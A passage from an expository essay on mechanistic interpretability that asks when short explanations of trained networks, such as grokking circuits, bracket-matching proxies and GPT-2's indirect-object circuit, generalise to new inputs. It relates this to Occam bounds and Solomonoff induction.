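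The trigonometric algorithm is much shorter than the table, but it does not specify how the network's 512 neurons carry out step 2. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of them roughly follow a formula of sines and cosines with a single frequency. Each formula needs at least nine coefficients: a constant, a sine and cosine for each input, and the four products of one input's terms with the other's. Two more numbers describe each neuron's effect on the answer, for a total of about 4,800 learned constants, or 38,000 bits at 8 bits each. The other 79 neurons fit less well, and listing their incoming and outgoing weights takes another 20,000 constants, or about 160,000 bits. By this estimate, an explanation of the neurons alone is more than twice as long as the table.

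*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter explanation for the neurons in a related type of network, which adds modulo 59. These networks use a variant that *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the Pizza algorithm. The network averages the positions of the two inputs instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The average is a point at half the summed angle, and the network then doubles that angle. Earlier researchers had checked the doubling by trying every input, but had not explained how the neurons do it.

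Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, k now stands for the frequency as an angle per unit, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, at its own value of φ. If the rectangles were evenly spaced, one formula could describe them all. In the trained network the spacing is irregular, so anyone who wants to know the error has to record the position and width of each rectangle.

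The 512 neurons therefore need 1,024 constants. At 8 bits each, plus about 2 bits per neuron to name its frequency, they take roughly 9,400 bits, compared with 20,500 for a table of all 3,481 answers. The explanation is shorter than the table but much longer than the formula for the integral alone. Yip and colleagues also used it to bound the neurons' error without running them on every pair, which is the idea behind compact proofs.

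The number of frequencies also varies between networks that compute the same function, and a network that uses more of them is no less general. Four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the same settings used three or four frequencies instead of five. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), some simple networks without attention use half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113.

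A general algorithm can seem to need a long description only because researchers described it in an unsuitable language. Earlier analyses found that networks that multiply modulo a prime used all frequencies at once, which suggested a complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of waves, which suit addition but not multiplication. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the waves are defined over the exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

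### Grokking as a break-even point

The network that adds modulo 113 first memorised its training pairs. By about epoch 1,400, it answered all of them correctly but failed on most others. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, an example of grokking.

To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs at each stage and measured how much worse it did on its training pairs. The drop in performance grew steadily between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary test loss barely changed, so the network was already relying more and more on the trigonometric algorithm. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, and the test loss fell sharply.

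They suggest a reason that resembles the break-even point between a program and a table. The more training pairs there are, the more complex a memorised solution has to be, but the general solution stays the same. Their results for other moduli broadly fit this idea:

| Modulus | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 840 (30%) | No generalisation with standard weight decay, but grokking with five times as much |
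| 113 | 3,830 (30%) | Grokking |
| 401 | 16,100 (10%) | Memorisation only |
| 401 | 48,200 (30%) | Immediate generalisation |

The number of examples needed to break even varies with the modulus, since 3,830 pairs were enough for modulus 113 but 16,100 were too few for modulus 401.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it gives the right answer a high score with a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Training rewards high scores for the right answer, and weight decay penalises a large norm, so together they strengthen the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but takes longer to learn.

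Varma and colleagues compared the two kinds of circuit by training some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise, and others on enough data to make them use the trigonometric algorithm. As the number of training examples grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score, while the general networks needed the same norm regardless of the number of examples. The two kinds should therefore be equally efficient at some critical number of examples.

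The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the general solution from the full dataset and continued training it on a small subset of it. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to near zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the final test accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. With so few examples, the memorising circuit was more efficient, just as the table of single-digit sums is shorter than a program for addition.

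Near the critical dataset size, both circuits might also contribute to the network's output. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six networks settled at intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%.

This is good evidence that pressure towards efficient solutions can lead a network to learn a general algorithm. But parameter norm differs from description length, because doubling every weight doubles the norm but hardly changes the number of bits needed to write the weights down. Varma and colleagues also found that some memorising circuits were more efficient than general ones, so efficiency favours general circuits only when there is enough data.

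### Later evidence on the weight norm

Several later studies found that the norm falls before a network generalises. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), this happened in all 14 runs with a clear delay between memorising and generalising. The norm at memorisation did not predict the length of the delay, but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width had similar norms when they grokked, and concluded that the general solution becomes accessible once the norm falls below a threshold.

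*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) makes a fixed threshold less plausible. Under ordinary training, its networks again generalised at similar norms. But holding the norm at different values throughout training changed how long grokking took, and no single value acted as a barrier. This experiment controlled the norm directly, so it is better evidence about the norm's causal role than the similar norms in freely trained networks.

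Other networks generalise while their norm rises. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports this for modular addition and subtraction without weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites two earlier counterexamples, one on modular addition and one on images of handwritten digits. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) lists instability in the training algorithm as one of the other explanations.

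These counterexamples show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. They do not show that the general circuit is less efficient, because a circuit's efficiency depends on how much norm it needs to reach a given score. Without weight decay, a network can keep increasing its weights to become more confident, so its norm can rise even if the general circuit needs less norm for any given score. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain grokking without weight decay, and speculate that gradient descent, the standard training method, has a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues did not observe grokking in their networks without regularisation, but they did when they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

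### Telling a needed exception from a patch

A general algorithm may have many exceptions, so a researcher needs a way to distinguish them from patches that only repair known errors. The researcher can try to derive each exception, and the set of inputs it applies to, from the definition of the task without using the observed answers. An exception that follows only from the observed data is a patch.

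The clause about years divisible by 100 but not by 400 passes because it is part of the definition of the Gregorian calendar, and it also gives the right answer for 2200. The exception "not 1900 or 2100" is correct for those two years but fails for 2200, and only the choice of covered years explains why it stops at 2100. Likewise, adding the correct value for n = 40 to the prime formula leaves it wrong at n = 41. Timsort's restriction to neighbouring runs passes because it follows from the requirement to keep equal items in their original order.

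A general rule can need a long description because some of the exceptions it must include follow no pattern. For example, a rule for forming English plurals is still general if it lists every irregular plural, but not if it lists only those in the training text.

The test is about the task, so a researcher should not use it to simplify an explanation of a network. If a network stores 1900 and 2100 as separate exceptions, a faithful explanation has to include them, even though they are patches. Including them also lets the researcher predict that the network will get 2200 wrong.

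The test requires a definition of the task that does not depend on the examples. Such definitions exist for calendars, sorting and modular addition. For a task such as judging whether a message is polite, people may have only examples, and would then have to try new inputs to find out whether an exception is a patch.

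## Simplified models that stop matching the network

In most of the cases so far, the explanation still described the network on new inputs, but the network got the task wrong. An explanation can also match the network on every covered input but not on new ones, as happened with the bracket classifiers that judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol.

Researchers can measure this failure by replacing one component of the network with a simplified version, or proxy, that works as the explanation describes, then checking whether the network's predictions stay the same. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

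### Matching brackets by depth

The first networks continue strings of balanced brackets of 20 types. The 200,000 training strings nest brackets at most 10 deep. The network must predict which type of bracket to close. After `([{}]`, for example, only the round bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

A short algorithm solves this task. Like a general algorithm for closing Python lists, it keeps a running depth, which is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 after the successive characters of `([{}]`. The bracket to close is the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. Here the current depth is 1, and `(` is the only opening bracket at that depth.

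Each network has two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appears to compute the depth, and the second appears to find the matching opening bracket. For this search, it gives every position two lists of 32 numbers, a query and a key. It then compares the current position's query with the key of each earlier position and gives more attention to positions whose keys match more closely.

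Friedman and colleagues built three kinds of proxy for this search:

- Projection keeps only a few directions of the queries and keys. The researchers collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition, a standard method, to find the directions along which they vary most. The proxy keeps each vector's position along the first few directions and discards the rest.
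- Clustering sorts the same queries and keys into groups of similar vectors and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group. With 16 groups, 4 bits are enough to name the group a key belongs to.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the position with the highest score, where the original head spreads some of it over other positions. It doesn't depend on any sample of strings.

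The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged and recorded how far the attention moved and whether the network still predicted the same bracket.

### Four dimensions are enough for familiar structures

The structure of a string is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types, so `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. The researchers tested the proxies on strings with familiar structures, strings with new structures, and strings with deeper nesting than in training.

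| Test strings | Accuracy of the original network | Projection | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures, new combinations of bracket types | 100% | Nearly 100% agreement with only four dimensions | Matches the network |
| New structures | Nearly 100% | Agreement falls considerably | Matches the network |
| Greater depths, up to 20 | About 75% | Agreement falls | Slightly more accurate than the network |

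A researcher who tested only familiar structures would conclude that 28 of the 32 dimensions hardly matter. Using the simplified model, they would then predict that the network fails on many new structures, although it handles almost all of them. Clustering also led to an underestimate of how well the network handles new structures.

Agreement also fell on strings with new structures and at most 32 symbols. Strings with familiar structures have at most 30 symbols, so length alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

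Fifteen pairs of brackets can form 9,694,845 structures if we ignore the depth limit, so a fresh string from the same source as the training strings almost always has a structure that the network has never seen. Friedman and colleagues tested such strings, and the results were nearly the same as on long strings with new structures. In the terms used here, the proxy therefore fails in-distribution, and the familiar structures were an unrepresentative sample. A random sample of fresh strings would have revealed this failure.

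### What the discarded directions do

The errors suggest some of what the proxies lose. When the original network chooses the wrong bracket at a familiar depth, it usually attends to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. In `([{}]`, that would mean attending to `{` instead of `(` and predicting `}`. A proxy with eight dimensions makes the same kind of mistake. One of the strongest directions in the queries and keys separates odd depths from even ones, so a proxy can keep this coarse distinction and still confuse depth 1 with depth 3.

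The eight-dimensional proxy fails in the same way as the network only up to depth 10. At depths 11 and 12, the proxy does badly while the network often succeeds. The proxy can therefore help explain the network's mistakes at familiar depths but not at new ones.

A made-up example shows how a direction with little variance can matter. Suppose a network adds two internal numbers, x and y, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. On the covered inputs, x is 10 or −10 and y is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The variance of x is 100 and that of y is 1, so x accounts for about 99% of the total. The sum always has the same sign as x, so a proxy that keeps only x agrees with the network every time. On new inputs where x is 0.5 or −0.5 and y is still 1 or −1, y determines the answer, and the proxy agrees only half the time.

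Trained networks can also give an important feature little variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists. Yet when the researchers plotted one network's internal states along the two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the easy fact. Someone looking at this plot would think that the network ignored the four entries that determine the hard fact.

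Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but didn't close it. Variance therefore depends partly on how difficult a feature is and when the network learned it, so it is a poor measure of how much the feature matters to the output.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that their proxies miss such weak features. They also point out that the choice of data may be a cause, because clusters fitted to strings of depth 10 or less have no centres for greater depths. Adding deeper strings to the sample might help, but researchers can only add the kinds of input they have already thought of, and a larger sample would not necessarily give a weak feature more variance.

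### A proxy that is better at the task than the network

One-hot attention errs in the opposite direction, by giving correct answers where the original network may fail. On deeply nested strings, the original head may give the correct bracket more attention than any other single bracket, yet the network may still predict the wrong one. Suppose the head gives 0.4 of its attention to the correct `(` and 0.3 to each of two `[` brackets. It outputs a weighted average in which square brackets outweigh round ones by 0.6 to 0.4, so the network may predict `]`. One-hot attention uses only the `(`, so the simplified model correctly predicts `)`.

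Friedman and colleagues found the largest improvements at greater depths and where the original head's attention peaked at the right place. The proxy is simpler than the network and closer to the general algorithm, so it overestimates how well the network handles deep nesting.

A researcher therefore can't correct for simplification by assuming that the real network always generalises better, or always worse, than its proxy. A proxy can also match the network on one kind of new input but not on another. One-hot attention matched the network on new structures and failed only at new depths.

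### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on networks that predict the next character of computer code. The networks have four layers with four attention heads each and were trained on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers simplified one head at a time by projection and counted how many of the network's correct predictions stayed the same. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on other Java functions.

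The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which are often predictable from nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. The simplification worked worst for a head that seems to look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. When the researchers kept 16 of this head's 64 dimensions, predictions within repeated names stayed the same in 75% of cases in Java but in as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language, so the simplified head made copying look more specific to Java than it was.

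Some new kinds of input caused no gap. The proxies did no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. In another experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Agreement between the proxies and the networks didn't fall when the instructions combined "jump" with other words for the first time, but it fell slightly when the outputs were longer than any in training. Earlier work found that networks that generalise well in this task represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so a proxy fitted to those verbs would work for "jump" as well.

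All these networks are small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

A well-known circuit in a language model shows the same problem without any compression of vectors. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes such sentences, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. They summarised it as an algorithm with three steps:

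1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to", so that Mary's name also repeats. The algorithm then removes both names and has nothing left to output. In a longer version, Mary occurs three times and John twice, so a rule that suppresses the most frequent name would give the wrong answer.

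GPT-2 small still assigns Mary the higher probability in both versions. The researchers scored the model by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the right name's probability and the wrong name's. They also scored the circuit alone, holding everything outside it at average values.

| Prompt | Network's score | Isolated circuit's score | Circuit's score divided by network's |
|---|---|---|---|
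| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A score of 2.118 means the network gives Mary about 8 times the probability of John, compared with about 33 times on the original prompts. The isolated circuit's score, however, is nearly the same on both sets of prompts.

The circuit succeeds here because of the way researchers test circuits. Some of its heads detect a repeated name, and others use that signal to suppress the name. In the original prompts only "John" repeats, so the published circuit includes the connections that carry the signal about the second "John" and leaves out those that would carry it for a second "Mary". On the new prompts, the test therefore cuts off the signal about "Mary", and the circuit suppresses only "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full network, one of the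 suppressing heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

On the new prompts, the isolated circuit gets the right answers for a reason that doesn't apply to the full network, and the three-step algorithm describes neither of them. A researcher who checked only the circuit's answers would mistake its success for confirmation of the explanation. Like the hypothetical network that steps up to the next prime, the full network does the task correctly where its explanation fails.

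Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits that do describe the network on the new prompts. They kept all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the published circuit, and added 10 connections for each extra "Mary". The new circuits reproduce a little more than three quarters of the network's score. The researchers conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its heads do keep their roles, but its list of connections was incomplete. The three-step algorithm also needs a rule for choosing between two repeated names, which the researchers have only partly identified. One head attends mostly to whichever name comes first, and the network does better when that name is the right answer.

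### Whether explanations are meant to be local

Defenders of such explanations can reply that no one claimed the explanations would hold more generally. Wang and colleagues explained how one model completes one kind of sentence, and Nainani and colleagues accept that there is no prior reason to expect a circuit found with one prompt format to work for others. Inputs outside an explanation's stated domain don't refute it.

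Geiger and colleagues grant much of this. When the goal is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to see what more anyone could ask for than an accurate causal account. But they argue that researchers almost never have such a narrow goal. Researchers observe a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know about the rest. They also want to predict the effects of further training, and the tasks they care about rarely have exact boundaries.

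To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, however contrived, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Geiger and colleagues still count this as implementation in a minimal sense, but not necessarily as a good explanation. There is little reason to expect a contrived translation to give the right values for the algorithm's variables on new inputs. Testing new inputs, rather than settling for a local match, is therefore one way to tell a useful translation from a contrived one.

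Reading an explanation locally protects it from counterexamples, but it means giving up the claim that the network runs a general algorithm. The domain is also difficult to state correctly. The four-dimensional proxy succeeded on familiar structures, but one could not tell from this that its domain excluded most fresh strings from the same source.

### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Several recent papers propose judging explanations by their predictions about new inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why with an imaginary English-to-Spanish translation system. In its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one of its neurons makes the translation masculine. The neuron might respond to the person's stated gender, or it might respond to the profession, which would be a bias. Both descriptions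 fit every training sentence, but they make different predictions for a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

Lee and colleagues want claims about how a network works to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four common families of methods, by their own judgement rather than by experiment, and found that none met all three standards. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, recommends testing an explanation on new inputs that leave the proposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. The explanation should predict when the network will succeed on these inputs and when it will fail.

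*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this idea to five tasks. One task asks whether an item costs between two given prices. The researchers first find the internal values that carry the comparison on familiar prompts with dollar signs. They then run the network on an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with lira signs, and copy the corresponding values from that run into runs on several familiar prompts. If those runs produce the answer the network gave to the unfamiliar prompt, the answer probably came from the usual mechanism, and the researchers predict that it is correct.

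Each method was scored by how reliably it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The new method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the network's confidence or internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

The method has to run the network on each new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't identify in advance which inputs will cause problems. It also relies on the usual mechanism giving correct answers. The network that closes Python lists got long nested lists wrong while using its usual averaging mechanism, so this method would probably have marked those answers as correct.

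Li and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation can be worth having for its predictions alone, even if the internal pattern it relies on doesn't cause the behaviour. They compare this to engineers specifying an instrument's tolerances, which tell users where it may fail. Their results on brackets seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that causal features predict best, but the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many networks would follow. A pattern that tends to develop alongside a rule can help predict whether a network will follow that rule, even if the pattern doesn't help carry it out.

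A prediction test also needs a baseline group who receive no explanation, because people can often predict a capable network's behaviour by working out the right answer themselves. On the sentences in which both names repeat, someone who expected GPT-2 small to choose the sensible name would have done better than someone who applied the three-step algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends showing people an explanation, asking them to predict the network's behaviour on inputs they haven't seen, and comparing their accuracy with the baseline group's.

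## What a short explanation guarantees on inputs of the same kind

A researcher can sometimes bound how often an explanation will fail on new inputs without testing any of them. The new inputs must come from the same source as the inputs the explanation covers. This follows from the Occam bound, which Blumer and colleagues proved in 1987.

Suppose an explanation takes K bits and matches the network on m inputs drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, it disagrees with the network on at most this share of the source's inputs:

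(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a 1,000-bit explanation, 100,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 693.1 + 4.6, so the share is about 0.7%. Here δ is the 1% risk of drawing a sample that some worse explanation of the same length happens to fit.

### Why few short explanations fit by luck

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) proves the bound for a learner that looks for the rule behind labelled examples. In interpretability, the labels are the network's outputs and the explanation is the candidate rule.

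Call an explanation bad if it disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of the source's inputs. A bad explanation matches the network on one random input with probability less than 1 − ε. It matches on m independent inputs with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^K explanations of K bits, so the probability that any bad one matches on all m inputs is at most

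2^K × e^(−εm).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

The researcher may choose the explanation after seeing all m inputs, because the argument covers every explanation of K bits at once. If the researcher writes the explanation down first and then draws fresh inputs, there is only one candidate and the term K ln 2 disappears. If the explanation then agrees with the network on 660 fresh inputs, the guarantee is the same 0.7%, whether the explanation takes 1,000 bits or a million. A short explanation gives a guarantee without this fresh test, but fresh inputs are often easy to get.

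A standard variant of the bound allows for explanations that are almost right. It adds a margin of √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m) to the share of disagreements in the sample. The rules for Charton's base-10 GCD network take about 100 bits, and his 99.9% figure suggests about 100 disagreements on 100,000 random pairs. The margin is then 1.9 percentage points, so the rules describe the network on at least 98% of random pairs. This guarantees only that the rules are faithful to the network, which gets the GCD right on just 84.7% of random pairs.

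### Conditions on the sample and the code

The inputs must be independent. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 sentence templates and fills each with 100 pairs of names. If the network's behaviour depends only on the template, the 100,000 prompts count as only 1,000 independent ones, and the bound for a 1,000-bit explanation rises from 0.7% to 70%. An unrepresentative sample can also mislead, as happened when Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket networks were tested on familiar structures.

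The researcher must also fix the code before seeing the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with functions that take and return whole numbers from 0 to 18. A function returns 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11, which suggests f(x) = x. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits the same three values and is 9 for x = 0.

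Each formula belongs to a class of 361 functions. One class contains all straight lines, a₁x + a₀, and the other contains all cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. A code made for either class uses only about 8.5 bits per function. But the proof of the bound depends on how many candidates there were before anyone saw the data, not on how simple a formula looks. The terms x³ − 4x² come from a formula built to fit the three observed values, so the bound does not apply to the cubics. Three values are too few for a useful bound in any case, but the same problem can arise with any number of them.

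### Errors on rare inputs and new sources

Even when these conditions hold, all the permitted errors may fall on one kind of input. The explanation that the base-24 Collatz network computes the long Collatz successor has an error rate well below 0.7%, but it is wrong for every number whose binary form ends in eleven or more 1s. These numbers make up one in 1,024 odd numbers.

If a group makes up a share p of the source's inputs, the guarantee within the group weakens from ε to ε/p. With an ε of 0.7%, an explanation could be wrong on 7% of a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, and on all of a group that makes up a thousandth. To guarantee an error rate of at most 0.7% within the smaller group, the researcher needs 100 million inputs from the original source, or 100,000 drawn from the group itself, which is possible only if the researcher has already thought of the group. Charton's stratified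 test set is built this way, with inputs drawn separately for each GCD.

The bound places no constraint on inputs that the source never produces. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) analyse the intermediate case, in which a new source makes rare inputs common. They define ρ as the smallest ratio of a set's probability under the old source to its probability under the new one, among all sets of inputs with probability at least ε under the new source. To guarantee an error of at most ε on the new source, a researcher needs roughly 1/ρ times as many samples from the old one.

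This quickly becomes impractical, as Charton's two ways of drawing numbers show. If two numbers are drawn uniformly between 1 and 1,000,000, the probability that both have a single digit is 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Under log-uniform sampling, it is 1/36. The ratio is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so more than 3 × 10¹³ samples would be needed instead of 100,000, although there are only 10¹² possible pairs. If the old source never produces some inputs that are common under the new one, ρ is zero and no number of samples is enough. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that most cases of practical interest may be of this kind.

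### A patched rule costs only a few more bits

Suppose an explanation E matches the network on every input up to size N. The rule "use E up to size N, then F" matches equally well on those inputs, whatever F is. If N is 1,000 and F is the single symbol 0, this rule might need nine more symbols than E in the 32-symbol language used for the prime formula. Four are for switching from E to F (a variable, a comparison sign and two marks to separate the cases), four are for the number 1,000, and one is for F. At 5 bits per symbol, that adds 45 bits.

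If E takes 1,000 bits, the patched rule takes 1,045, and the bound for 100,000 inputs rises from 0.70% to 0.73%. Both guarantees can hold because the two rules agree on every input the source produces, though they may disagree on every input beyond N.

A researcher who picks the shortest explanation will choose E even if the network runs the patched rule, because the two give the same output on every covered input. Since the researcher would choose E in either case, the choice is not evidence about which rule the network runs.

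A patch can depend on something other than size. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. It could learn to answer correctly when that pixel is red and to give the opposite answer when it is yellow. They compare this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In 1946 he defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards, so every emerald anyone has seen fits both "green" and "grue".

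"Grue" is more complicated than "green" only in a language that treats "green" and "blue" as basic words. Goodman argued this by defining "bleen" as blue until the same date and green afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define green as "grue until the date, and bleen afterwards", so for them green would be the patched rule. The 45 bits that separate E from its patched version therefore depend on the language.

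A neural network may need more layers to compute a general rule than to compute one that works only on short inputs. A transformer that answers in a single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, and longer inputs may require more steps.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Defenders of compression can accept all this. They argue that nobody can learn anything without preferring some rules to others that fit the data equally well, and that a preference for short programs is the best one available.

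Ebtekar and colleagues make the first half of the argument by counting. In their example with numbers from 0 to 18, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observed values. These functions split evenly over the 19 possible outputs for x = 0, with 19¹⁵ functions giving each output. A learner that treats every function as equally likely therefore learns nothing about x = 0. This is an example of a No Free Lunch theorem. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because working out which functions tend to occur is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Even evolution needs an initial population in which some functions are more common than others.

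Ray Solomonoff proposed a preference for short programs in 1964. In his setup, coin flips determine the program given to a universal computer, which can run any program. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the probability. Solomonoff's predictor, M, gives each sequence of bits the probability that the computer's output begins with it. M therefore averages over all the programs that fit, including the patched ones, rather than using only the shortest.

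Now suppose the data come from some process μ, which may be random, and that a program of K bits describes it. This program is part of the average, so M gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that μ gives it. Over a sequence of any length, M's total surprise can exceed that of μ by at most K bits. Solomonoff's convergence theorem follows from this:

Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (K ln 2)/2.

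Here M_t and μ_t are the probabilities that M and μ assign to a 1 at step t, given all the earlier bits, and E is the average over sequences that μ produces. The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite limit, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

When the process involves no chance, the theorem limits how many mistakes M can make. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability below one half, it incurs more than 1 bit of surprise, so this can happen fewer than K times, however long the sequence. If the data follow a rule of 1,000 bits, M makes fewer than 1,000 such mistakes.

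This is an important improvement on the Occam bound, because the data need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. But M receives the right answer after every prediction. If the data follow the patched rule of 1,045 bits, M will probably keep predicting E's outputs after N, get the first ones wrong, and then adjust. The theorem limits how many mistakes M makes but not where they occur. An explanation that a researcher settled on using the covered inputs gets no such corrections.

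### Which information counts as available

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Solomonoff's preference for short programs depends on language as much as the choice between green and grue does. Ebtekar and colleagues propose to resolve this by giving the computer access to all the information the learner already has. A program is then short if most of what it uses is already in existing software, data and books. They call this the learner's information vantage point.

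Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do better than Solomonoff's predictor, M, only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks, up to a constant that depends on the computer. A program containing next year's sports results would predict them perfectly, but nobody can write it today. The theorem guarantees that no realistic alternative will be much better than M, though M's own predictions may still be inaccurate. M is uncomputable, so the paper presents it as an ideal, not as a usable method.

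I don't think this argument supports inferring a network's behaviour from a short description of its outputs. An interpretability researcher usually has the network's parameters, so they are part of the vantage point. Given the parameters, "run the network" is a very short program that gives the right output on every input, including those beyond N. On these terms, a researcher who relies on E instead is ignoring available information.

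### Whether training favours short programs

The case for compression would be much stronger if training produced short programs more often than long ones. Under Solomonoff's weights, a 45-bit patch is 2⁴⁵ times less likely than E. All the patches that use the same 20-bit switch, with every possible N and F, together have less than a millionth of E's weight. If training produced networks with these odds, researchers could safely ignore patches.

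Some interpretability researchers believe something like this. They regard deep learning as a practical form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs built from small, reusable parts. They often cite the modular addition network, which replaced memorised answers with a trigonometric algorithm although both fitted the training data. They also point out that the number of parameters needed to approximate an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Networks of practical size can still handle images with a million pixels, so the functions they learn must have some special structure, and it is plausible that these functions are built from simple parts. The argument shows that networks can find such programs, but not that they usually do or that they prefer the shortest.

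Ebtekar and colleagues cite more direct evidence. A disproportionate share of wide networks with random weights compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A random search for a network that fits the data is therefore likely to find one of these simpler functions. The researchers leave open whether this extends to short programs in general and to practical training methods.

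Weight decay might also favour short programs, since it keeps the parameter norm small. The obvious objection is that parameter norm differs from description length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, avoids this objection by considering only the smallest norm with which a network can compute a given function. The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited working memory. Each weight is a whole number of fixed steps. Let W be the smallest possible sum of the squared weights, measured in steps, and K the length in bits of the shortest program for the function. Musat proves that, as K grows, the ratio of W to

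K / log₂ K

approaches 1. By this formula, a function whose shortest program takes a million bits needs a W of about 50,000.

The proof shows that a program can reproduce a network by listing its nonzero weights. There are at most W of these, and locating each takes about log₂ W bits, so the program needs about W log₂ W bits. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of its zero and nonzero weights, with each nonzero weight encoding about log₂ K bits.

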